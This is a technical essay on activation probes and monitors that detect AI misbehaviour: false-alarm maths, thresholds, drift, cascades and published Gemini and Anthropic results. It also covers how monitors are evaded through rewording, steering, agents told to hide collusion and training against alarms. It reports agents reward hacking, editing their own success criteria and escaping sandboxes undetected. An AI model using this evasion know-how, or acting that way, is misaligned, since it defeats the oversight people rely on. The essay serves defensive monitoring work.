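
A much larger share of alarms is correct when the misbehaviour is common. Goodfire's study of reward hacking found it in at least half of the runs in every test. If half of all runs involve cheating, 99% of alarms from the same probe are correct. A probe that works well against cheating on coding tasks could therefore be nearly useless against rare sabotage, even with the same recall and FPR.

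### False alarms over a long agent run

An agent may take hundreds of steps in one task, and a monitor that scores every step has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. If each step has a false-alarm probability p and the n steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1% per step, a 200-step run has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance at 1%, the developer would need a false positive rate of about 0.005% per step.

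Steps in the same run are rarely independent. An agent that spends an hour editing a firewall may trigger all its false alarms in that hour. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that without independence, a per-step false-alarm rate of p only places the rate for a run of n steps between p and n × p, here 0.1% to 20%. The developer therefore has to measure false alarms on whole runs.

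A low false-positive rate per step can still produce many false alarms per run. FAR.AI set its sabotage thresholds at a false-positive rate of 1% per step, and an honest run in its office tasks had about 31 steps. If false alarms were independent across steps, about 27% of honest runs would set off at least one.

*Models watching models* (Olickel, 2026) reports results from Jev, a fast classifier that is not known to be an activation probe. Jev scored 220,297 tool calls from real agent logs and flagged 3,814 of them, or 1.73%. At that rate, a run with 200 calls would get three or four flags on average. Some flags were correct, including cases where agents had edited their own success criteria. Olickel considers the classifier useful but would not trust it to secure agents.

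Long runs also give a monitor more chances to catch sabotage. If a saboteur needs five dangerous steps and the monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it catches at least one step in 97% of runs. A developer can therefore set a strict threshold and still catch most sabotage of this kind. When sabotage takes a single step, such as deleting a backup, the monitor has only one chance to catch it.

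Gao tested how well probes with high AUROCs work as alarms. In one experiment, an agent running on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model read tool results containing hidden malicious instructions. The agent attempted each case ten times, and probes used its activations from before its next action to predict whether it would follow those instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 across attempts. Gao then set a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, counting a case as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts set off the probe. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once.

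Counting alarms over ten attempts is stricter than most deployments require, and the 38 cases fell just short of Gao's preset minimum of 40. Gao's results on single inputs were better. For high-stakes conversations, adding activations to a word-based classifier raised recall from 38% to 64% at a threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed public account of preparing probes for a large commercial service. It describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

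These probes monitor what the user asks for, so their results are not evidence that a probe can detect the model's own intent. The results are good evidence about claim 3, because the researchers deliberately tested the probes on material that differed from their training data. That data had about 3,200 examples, nearly all short. The table shows the results for the design the researchers chose for further experiments.

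| Test set | Contents | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Coding requests, many from real users | 0.7% flagged |
| Ordinary long prompts | Coding requests with whole code repositories attached, over 900,000 tokens on average | 1.2% flagged |
| Short hard negatives | Legitimate security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked | 6.7% flagged |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Conversations that develop like an attack but stay harmless | 11.5% flagged |
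| Short attacks | Harmful requests chosen and labelled by security experts | 8.6% missed |
| Long attacks | Harmful requests placed before, after or among code repositories | 3.0% missed |
| Multi-turn attacks | Conversations that gradually become malicious | 26.3% missed |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks with published disguises applied | 2.4% missed |
| Rewritten attacks | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro turned into stories | 42.5% missed |

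A false positive rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts. The rate for short hard negatives is nearly ten times as high and much less certain. The published percentages are consistent with the probe flagging 10 of 149 test prompts, and with a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%.

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates on a separate validation set. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic (such as coding requests), 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on hard negatives (such as legitimate security questions). False alarms on ordinary traffic had the highest weight because the team wanted ordinary users almost never to be affected.

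Those weights penalize false alarms less severely than they seem to, because they apply to rates and attacks are rare. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, ten of them dangerous, one extra percentage point of false alarms means 10,000 more false alarms and adds 50 to the weighted sum, while an extra point of misses means 0.1 more missed attacks and adds 5. At that base rate, one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms.

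The team had first given misses a weight of 1. At that weight, the same probe design flagged only 0.2% of ordinary short prompts and 2.0% of short hard negatives, but it missed 16.7% of short attacks and 69.6% of rewritten ones. The researchers judged that this was too many misses and raised the weight to 5. The choice of weight depends on how much harm an attack does and how much a false alarm annoys a user, so it has no technically correct answer.

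A single overall score can also hide differences that matter when attacks are rare. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them, tried about 2,500 probe designs. The best one's overall score showed no statistically significant difference from the selected probe's. But it flagged 0.1% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, or 1,000 false alarms per million instead of 7,000. Many developers would prefer it for that reason, even though it missed 9.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%.

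### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe scores each token, and the monitor has to combine those scores into one decision. How it combines them turned out to matter a great deal for long prompts.

The simplest method averages the token scores. Suppose each harmless token scores −1, each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5, and the threshold is 0. In a 200-token prompt the mean is 2, so the monitor raises an alarm. In a 900,000-token prompt where the rest is harmless code, the mean is −0.999, so the monitor misses the request.

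A moving average gives the most weight to recent tokens. With s as a token's score, Kramár and colleagues used

average after this token = ½ × s + ½ × average after the previous token

and kept the highest value the average reached. In the example it climbs to almost 5 during the harmful request, however long the rest of the prompt is.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily and takes a weighted mean. This helps, but a long enough prompt still dilutes the signal. If each token of the harmful request counts 1,000 times as much as a harmless one, the weighted mean of the 900,000-token prompt is only −0.4.

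Taking the highest token score avoids dilution, but the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the prompt, as it does in a long agent run. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. As a compromise, the selected probe computes attention-weighted means over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. This reduces the influence of a single stray token while preserving a sustained signal.

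| How the monitor combines token scores | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe, weighted mean | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, highest single tokens | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
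| Attention probe, weighted mean, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations no longer fit in the training hardware's memory.

The linear probes are the closest to a red-team steering direction, and with the moving average, the linear probe flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. However, Kramár and colleagues had tuned their training for larger probes. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81 on a collection of public datasets, compared with 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression in an earlier study. A carefully fitted linear probe would probably do better on Gemini too. The comparison also doesn't include a linear probe with ten-token windows, so it doesn't show how much of the selected probe's success came from the windows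 and how much from the small neural network that processes each activation first.

All these methods can run while a model reads or writes. An attention-weighted mean is one sum divided by another, so the monitor only has to store the two sums and update them at each token. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

### Cascades

Kramár and colleagues say that reviewing every exchange with a language model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service. The vendor Goodfire goes further, calling the use of a second model to judge outputs for reward hacking "slow and prohibitively expensive" and presenting its own probes as the way to monitor at scale in real time. Its claim is plausible for a developer who wants to review everything, but a cascade needs the language model for only a small part of the traffic.

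The probe itself takes little compute. Kramár and colleagues put the compute for their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that for a language-model classifier. Gao found that copying one layer's activations out of a running 7-billion-parameter model caused no measurable delay with one request at a time and a 0.067% delay with eight at once.

In the Gemini cascade, the probe has two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges those in between. The best version had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The paper reports that 8% of prompts went to Flash in its main comparison and about 3% in an appendix, and that a cascade could beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

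Prompts that score below the lower threshold never reach Flash, so it can't correct the probe's most confident misses. Flash also doesn't check prompts that score above the upper threshold, which is risky when attacks are rare. A developer who plans to refuse flagged requests might prefer to send every alarm to Flash.

The second stage's errors are unlikely to be independent of the first's. Gemini Flash flagged only 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14.1% of short hard negatives, and hard negatives also make up a disproportionate share of the probe's alarms. Suppose 1% of harmless traffic consists of short hard negatives and Flash reviews every alarm from the selected probe. For simplicity, assume that Flash's errors and the probe's are independent within each type of traffic.

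| Per million harmless exchanges | Number | Flagged by the probe | Still flagged after Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 990,000 | 6,930 | 21 |
| Hard negatives | 10,000 | 671 | 95 |

A developer who relied on Flash's 0.3% rate would expect it to leave 23 false alarms but would get about 116. Hard negatives make up only 1% of the traffic but more than 80% of the final false alarms. The developer should therefore estimate how well a second stage will work by testing it on harmless cases that the first stage has flagged.

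### Setting a threshold on real traffic

A developer can set the threshold by deciding what share of harmless exchanges is acceptable to flag, then finding the score that only that share exceeds. A recent sample of real traffic works better for this than a curated set, because it includes harmless requests that no test designer would think of. If dangerous exchanges are rare, the sample doesn't need labels. For example, if 1,000 of a million exchanges exceed the threshold and only ten in the whole sample are dangerous, the estimated false positive rate is off by at most 1% of its value.

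To set the threshold, the developer should rank scores for the same units that will set off alarms. For an agent, that means ranking runs by their highest score. The original threshold for Apollo's deception probes was too low because the published code ranked single tokens, while the alarm applied to whole answers.

Certifying a low FPR also requires a minimum number of independent harmless runs. If the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among n such runs, none of them sets off an alarm, so the earlier limit of about 3/n on the true FPR applies. Gao's exact version of this rule requires 59 runs to certify an FPR of at most 5%. The 200 steps of a single run count as one case.

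This minimum is only enough to certify a very cautious threshold, which may catch very little. With more data, the developer can lower the threshold. In one of Gao's tests, 372 harmless requests were enough to place the 5% threshold at the twelfth-highest score. Another test, on a web-browsing agent, had only 23 independent task templates with harmless runs. That was too few to certify even a 10% threshold, so Gao set none, although the probe's AUROC was 0.874.

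Measuring recall requires dangerous examples, most of which come from tests. Henry found no mention of activations in OpenAI's 51-page report on the July break-in or METR's 91-page one, so the best-documented real incident offers no probe scores to check a threshold against. A red team's transcripts are a reasonable substitute if the developer keeps some of them out of training.

The developer should compare candidate probes at the threshold they will use. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a probe to predict refusals and optimised it for low false positive rates (FPRs). Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold designed for an FPR of 10%, recall rose from 78% to 81% and the actual FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. At a threshold designed for 5%, however, recall fell from 72% to 57%.

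### Why thresholds drift

A threshold is correct only for traffic like the sample used to set it. Suppose the scores of harmless exchanges follow a bell curve and a change in the traffic raises all of them by half a standard deviation.

| Intended FPR | FPR after the change | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 times |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 times |
| 0.01% | 0.064% | 6.4 times |

Rare events require strict thresholds, which are the most sensitive to drift. AUROC does not change if drift raises benign and dangerous scores by the same amount.

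New prompts alone can cause drift. Rewording prompts broke the false-alarm guarantee for Mohsin and Rahman's collusion probes. In Gao's experiment with hidden instructions, thresholds set to keep false alarms below 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20% on new tasks. If the traffic had not changed, the chance of a gap that large would have been about 0.2%, so the new tasks must have differed from the old ones in some way that affected the scores.

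A new product can have the same effect, even if the model is unchanged. A threshold set on a chatbot's conversations may not suit a coding assistant, whose users paste in error messages and talk about killing processes. This is why Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on ordinary prompts unrelated to coding and tested them on coding prompts.

A new version of the model changes the activations, so even a probe that still ranks cases well needs a new threshold. The developer can find this threshold by running the new version on stored traffic before release.

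Because nearly all alarms are false, the total number of alarms closely follows the FPR, and developers can watch for drift without labels. At an FPR of 0.1%, a million independent exchanges should produce about 1,000 false alarms, give or take about 60. A rise to 1,500 is too large to be a plausible result of chance. Somebody then has to review a sample to find out whether the cause is drift or a wave of real attacks. A system that automatically raised the threshold to keep the number of alarms constant would hide such a wave.

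Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but may not restore recall. If a change raises the scores of harmless exchanges but not those of dangerous ones, the gap between the two groups shrinks, and a threshold that keeps the old false-positive rate will miss more attacks.

### What an alarm can justify

Responding to an alarm is worthwhile if the harm prevented when the alarm is real, multiplied by the odds that it is real, exceeds the harm the response does when the alarm is false. In the original example, the odds after the probe alone were about 1 to 1,050, so the response would have to prevent more than about 1,050 times as much harm in a real case as it causes in a false one. An independent second stage raises the odds to about 1 to 12, which lowers the threshold to about 12 times as much.

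| Response | Cost of a false alarm | When the odds usually justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Log the exchange | Storage and some loss of privacy | After the probe alone |
| Send it to a language model | One more model call | After the probe alone |
| Pause the agent for an automatic check | A few seconds | After the probe alone, before an irreversible step |
| Pause the agent for a person | Delay and a reviewer's time | After the second stage |
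| Refuse or end the task | A harmless user loses the service | After the second stage, at a strict threshold |

A probe is often best used to trigger a short pause. If the probe fires when an agent is about to transfer money, the system can hold the transfer while a language model reads the transcript, so the check comes before any harm. Ten thousand five-second pauses spread over a million exchanges would bother few users.

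A monitor that triggers refusals needs a much lower false-positive rate. At the 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic has reported for its classifiers, a million exchanges would produce 500 refusals if each flag led to one. At the Gemini probe's 0.7%, there would be 7,000. Some users would also be refused more often than others. A security professional who asks 20 legitimate questions, each with a 6.7% chance of a false alarm, has a 75% chance of at least one refusal if the errors are independent. A developer could reduce this risk by verifying such users and raising the flagging threshold for them.

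Full investigations are affordable for only a handful of alarms. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent about $400,000 on AI models to analyse the July incident. The material included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and some 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. Close reading is expensive when agents write this much, though routine checks cost far less.

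Some uses don't require any single alarm to be reliable. Goodfire suggests using its probes to find broken test environments and impossible tasks that encourage cheating, so that developers can fix them before training continues. If alarms go off in 60% of the runs on one task and 1% of the runs on similar ones, a developer should inspect the task, even without knowing which alarms are correct. Counting alarms by task could have drawn attention to the impossible tasks behind the July incident.

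## Monitors against users and models that adapt to them

A threshold can become wrong even when nobody is trying to defeat the monitor. Some users will try, and training can also unintentionally push a model toward lower scores. Claim 5 holds only if the monitor keeps working despite both.

### Obfuscated activations

An obfuscated activation is a dangerous one that scores below the alarm threshold. For a deception probe with direction w and threshold t, it is an activation h that a model produces while deceiving someone, with

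w·h < t

By this definition, every miss involves an obfuscated activation, even if nobody intended the miss. When users or models adapt to the monitor, misses become more common than one would expect from tests on ordinary examples.

One monitor can miss an activation that another catches. In the earlier toy case, the probe along (3, 1) had a threshold of 9, so it would miss a deceptive answer with the activation (2, 2), which scores 8. A probe along (1, 1) with a threshold of 3.5 also separates the original four answers, and it would catch the new one, which scores 4 on that probe.

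A linear probe on 4,096 activation values leaves 4,095 independent directions in which an activation can change without affecting the score. To evade the monitor, however, a change must also leave the harmful behaviour intact. If a model can't deceive anyone without moving along the probe's direction w, then lowering the score also prevents the deception. This may be the best argument for building monitors from steering experiments, but it applies only to directions whose removal stops the behaviour. When Mohsin and Rahman removed their collusion probe's direction, collusion still succeeded more than half as often as before.

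Four kinds of pressure can produce obfuscated activations, and they call for different defences.

| Source of pressure | What it can change | What it can learn about the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Users who see only text | The wording of requests | Whether the system refused |
| People with the weights | Requests, and their own copies of the model | The scores of any probe they build themselves |
| Someone steering the running model | The activations | Depends on their access |
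| Training that rewards a model for avoiding alarms | The weights that produce the activations | Whatever the reward reveals about alarms |

### Users who see only text

Google's Gemini probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten, even though its users would have seen only text. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a monitor can withstand such users. It describes a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system looks for harmful content in an exchange, so it does not test whether probes can detect a model's own intent.

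A linear probe scores every token as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply. If the score exceeds a threshold, a text classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judges the exchange. The system then combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe therefore still influences the decision after passing a case on. Both detectors evaluate the reply together with the prompt, because a reply that looks harmless alone may be harmful as an answer to a particular question.

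Training such a probe is awkward because each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score a reply before the model finishes it. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to ordinary training.

They first averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens. If one stray token scores 20 and the 15 around it each score −2, the average is (20 − 30)/16 ≈ −0.6, which is too low to trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0. Sixteen tokens that each score 3 would trigger it. In deployment, the system uses a moving average instead.

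They also changed how much each position in an exchange counts in training. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful, since half of its appearances carry the harmful label. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave position t, with smoothed score zₜ, the weight

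weight of position t = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

where the sum runs over all scored positions in the exchange. If three positions in a harmful exchange score −4, −4 and 4, the first two get about 0.03% of the weight each. The probe can score the opening as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on any position with a high score, so training punishes a single confident false alarm severely. That suits a system in which one alarm ends the reply.

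The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public chatbot dataset. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most. The probe combined activations from every layer, and about 1.4% of attacks got past it. Versions with fewer layers did worse, which is a bad sign for a red-team direction taken from one layer. The best probe nearly matched the Haiku classifier and beat a text classifier a third of Haiku's size, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

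### Why a probe and a text classifier work well together

The probe and the Haiku classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. They also beat a pair of text classifiers that cost more to run. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less on how to rank the attacks than the two text classifiers did, although all three were trained on the same data.

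The benefit of different errors follows from the formula for averages. Suppose two detectors each separate dangerous from harmless cases by d standard deviations, and their scores have a correlation of ρ within each group. Their average separates the groups by

d × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

With d = 3, one detector catches 46% of dangerous cases at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Averaging two detectors with a correlation of 0.9 raises recall to only about 50%, because the second mostly repeats the first's errors. With a correlation of 0.5, recall rises to 65%.

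The researchers chose the weights for these combinations on the test set, which slightly favours the combinations. Equal weights did almost as well, so this bias probably matters little.

### Results on real traffic and against red-teamers

Anthropic ran the finished system alongside real traffic for a month starting in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Some flagged exchanges may have been real attacks, so the false positive rate is at most 0.05%.

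Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get answers to eight target questions about such weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
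| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning a single method that got it to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unprotected model would give. This is a strong result for a system that refuses so little traffic.

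The final system also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the counts are too small to show that the probe made it more robust. At the text cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is not surprising. Even at the oldest system's rate, the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%, if attempts were independent. The reduction in compute is much clearer, since the system used an eighth as much as the text cascade, with no sign of weaker protection.

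Red-teaming by a limited group can also miss serious faults. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the text cascade either, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Outside experts might also find one for the system with the probe.

### Agents that know about the probe

Telling models about a monitor can also make it less effective. Mohsin and Rahman told every agent in their committee discussions that a monitor was reading its messages and internal state. With the probe and threshold unchanged, recall fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. False alarms also nearly disappeared, because most of the drop in recall came from lower scores for all agents, including those that weren't colluding.

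Under the bell-curve assumption, these figures are consistent with each other. If the original FPR was 1%, a drop of one standard deviation in every score would reduce recall from 87% to 55% and the FPR to about 0.04%. Lowering the threshold by the same amount would restore both, and Mohsin and Rahman recovered much of the lost recall by lowering theirs.

This remedy works only if the warning also lowers honest agents' scores. If it lowered only the colluders' scores, the threshold for a 1% FPR would not change and recall would remain at 55%. A developer who resets the threshold should therefore use scores from honest agents that have received the same warning. Deployed agents' training data will often include text about activation monitors, so testing agents without that information may be unrealistic.

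These agents had never practised against the probe or seen its scores, and Mohsin and Rahman left testing agents trained to beat it for future work. Instructions alone caused a loss of 32 percentage points, which suggests that training could cause a considerably larger one.

### Scoring the response as well as the prompt

A probe that scores only the prompt can't respond to anything that happens afterwards. To address this, *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposes response-time probing, in which a linear probe scores the model's activations at the first few tokens of its answer and the system stops the answer if the score is too high. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported. The theoretical argument does not depend on those results.

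A defence that compares an activation at one layer with a region of known harmless activations, and intervenes only when it falls outside, will miss any attack whose activations fall inside the region, whether it checks once or at every token. This is true almost by definition, since those activations are obfuscated ones. The argument doesn't show how easily anyone can produce them, and it applies equally to a response-time probe that uses one layer.

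Probing the response still helps because the beginning of the answer often shows whether the model will comply, even when the prompt doesn't. In long tasks, the first few tokens may be too early to tell. The model that had to choose whether to join a group conversation showed no clear sign of its decision until the end of its reasoning. Scoring throughout the reply, as Anthropic's system does, avoids having to guess when the model will decide.

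### People with access to the weights

Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can leave out the monitor. The danger for a developer is that someone could study a copy of the model before attacking a hosted version, or fine-tune a copy and pass it to people who do run monitors.

Researchers have defeated many activation monitors by optimising attacks directly against them. A developer who publishes a model's weights should therefore assume that a determined attacker can build a similar probe and practise against it. Keeping the real probe secret helps less than it seems to if it is a plain mean difference, because anyone with the weights and similar examples can compute a similar vector. If the probe is a steering direction that a red team has published, attackers already have access to it.

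A company that adopts a copy of a model fine-tuned by someone else also has to recheck the monitor, because even well-intentioned fine-tuning can cause false alarms. Resetting the threshold using harmless traffic corrects the false alarms, but it can't show whether the fine-tuning has also made the probe miss dangerous intent.

### Steering the running model

A monitor built from a steering direction works best against an attacker who steers along that same direction, because strong enough steering will always trigger the monitor.

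In *SteeringFrames*, Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) measured this on one model, which they steered through its input without editing its activations. With its threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, a probe along the steering direction flagged 91% to 100% of steered prompts. The AUROC of a probe along the refusal direction fell from 0.99 to 0.55. If the scores for both classes follow bell curves of equal width, that drop would reduce recall at the same false positive rate from about 95% to 7%.

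A developer who uses a refusal probe therefore needs a second detector for the steering itself. The developer could also watch for unusually low refusal scores, since a score that barely rises on a clearly dangerous request may mean the model is under attack.

Detection is much harder when the defender doesn't know which direction the attacker will use. The attacker could choose a refusal direction other than the monitored one, and steering at right angles to the monitored direction doesn't change the monitor's score at that layer.

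If someone has edited the activations directly, the developer can also run the recorded text through a clean copy of the model and score the new activations. When Mohsin and Rahman scored the episodes in which they had removed the collusion direction, their monitor still flagged every one. This result is encouraging, although the colluders' briefs may have helped. The check offers less protection when the steering comes through the input, because the clean copy has to process the same input. Someone who can edit a running model's activations may also be able to switch off the monitor.

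### Models trained to notice steering

A model can learn to report when it is being steered. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven chat models to say whether a vector had been added to their activations and to name the concept it represented. They trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the added vectors and named the concept in 71.2% of trials, with no false positives on unsteered prompts. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. Before this training, no model detected more than 8.1%.

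Their theory uses the covariance adjustment from the discussion of probe directions. Along the adjusted direction, Σ⁻¹v, a push a·v moves the score by

a × √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

standard deviations. In the earlier example with v = (3, 2) and variances of 9 and 1, the shift is 2.24a. At an FPR of 1%, the detector catches 11% of pushes with a = 0.5, 46% with a = 1 and 98% with a = 2. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar jump. It noticed almost nothing at strengths below 1 and more than 90% of pushes at a strength of 2.

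However, the trained models could miss unfamiliar directions. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained them on mean-difference vectors. Gemma detected 91% of vectors from logistic regression, which pointed in similar directions to the training vectors, but only 1% of vectors along the main axis of variation, which mostly did not. It detected none of the random directions in that test. An attacker might therefore avoid detection by using an unusual direction.

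Noticing steering didn't help the models resist it. In a test with vectors that favoured wrong answers to factual questions, steering succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often on all five trained models than on the originals. This was partly because the original models often produced nonsense under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also weakened safety. Even without steering, the trained Qwen model complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before training.

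The fine-tuning also lowered Gemma's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the strength of the fine-tuning to 70% brought the score back up to 66.5%, but detection fell from 95% to 77%. A separate probe for steering leaves the model unchanged, so it is more practical for a deployed system.

These results also matter for the red team, because a model that notices testers steering it may behave differently than in ordinary use. Misbehaviour that a direction seems to cause may then be partly a reaction to the test. Models that weren't trained to notice steering rarely did, so this is probably a small problem today.

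### Training that rewards a model for avoiding alarms

A developer with a good monitor may be tempted to train against it by penalising runs that set it off. This discourages only the misbehaviour that the monitor detects.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 training runs involve cheating and the monitor catches 30 of them. The developer discards those 30 and trains the model to imitate the others. If nothing else changes, cheating falls from 5% of runs to about 2%, while correct alarms fall from 3% to zero. The problem then appears to be gone, because the only cheating left is the kind the monitor misses.

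A penalty during reinforcement learning can also create new ways of escaping detection. Suppose cheating earns the model 1 point and each alarm subtracts 5. Cheating that the monitor catches 60% of the time loses 2 points on average, so training suppresses it, but a variant that the monitor catches 10% of the time gains half a point, so training reinforces it. This can happen without the model or the developer planning it, because training favours whatever combination of behaviour and activations earns the most reward.

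Developers have met the same problem with written reasoning. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends that, all else equal, developers avoid training a model's reasoning to "look nice". A model trained that way may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behavior. Activations seem harder to disguise because ordinary training doesn't reward them directly. But this advantage may disappear once an alarm affects the reward, because training then changes the weights that produce the activations.

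### Are models becoming harder to monitor?

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch a particular system. The institute tracks monitorability when it tests new models before release. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

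*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

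In another test, the models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. A monitor examined their actions but not their reasoning. The institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

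OpenAI has reported a similar trend. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as finding a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning.

These tests concern text and actions, so they strengthen the case for activation monitors but don't show that such monitors would do better. A model that solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything down has to do the work in its activations, where a probe might detect some of it. But a probe trained on a model that reasons in words may miss the same plan in a model that doesn't write it down. Scoring a probe on the same sandbox runs as the action monitor would settle which does better.

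### How developers can respond

Secrecy is most useful against users who see only text. A user learns from each refusal that one wording failed and can try another, and a patient attacker may try thousands. A system that logs alarms silently, or acts on them later, reveals much less. This can work for suspicious accounts, but not when the answer itself would be dangerous. Anthropic's system has to stop such an answer immediately, which reveals that the wording failed.

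A monitor can influence which model a developer ends up with even if it isn't part of the training reward. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms, the choice also favours versions whose dangerous intent the monitor misses. Using a monitor to find a broken training task carries less risk, provided the developer fixes the task for every run instead of removing only the flagged runs.

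Using several monitors makes an attacker's job harder because one input has to evade all of them, but it also increases false alarms. If any one of three monitors can raise the alarm and each has a false positive rate of 0.33%, together they will flag up to 1% of harmless cases. If each catches half of the dangerous cases, together they catch 87.5% when their misses are independent, but only half when they all miss the same cases.

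Three probes trained on similar examples may well share a weakness, just as the five deception probes all misclassified obedience as honesty. A probe and a text monitor are a better combination, and Anthropic's results support using them together.

Retraining a linear probe takes little compute, so a developer can respond quickly once somebody discovers an attack. Finding attacks that evade the monitor is harder, because reviewing flagged exchanges won't reveal them. If four exchanges in every million are dangerous but undetected, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 4% chance of including any. Developers therefore depend on red teams, incident reports and other monitors for new examples.

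The choice of red-team examples can make a monitor look much better than it is. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one text monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. A developer should use several sources of attacks and judge the monitor by the source whose attacks it misses most often.

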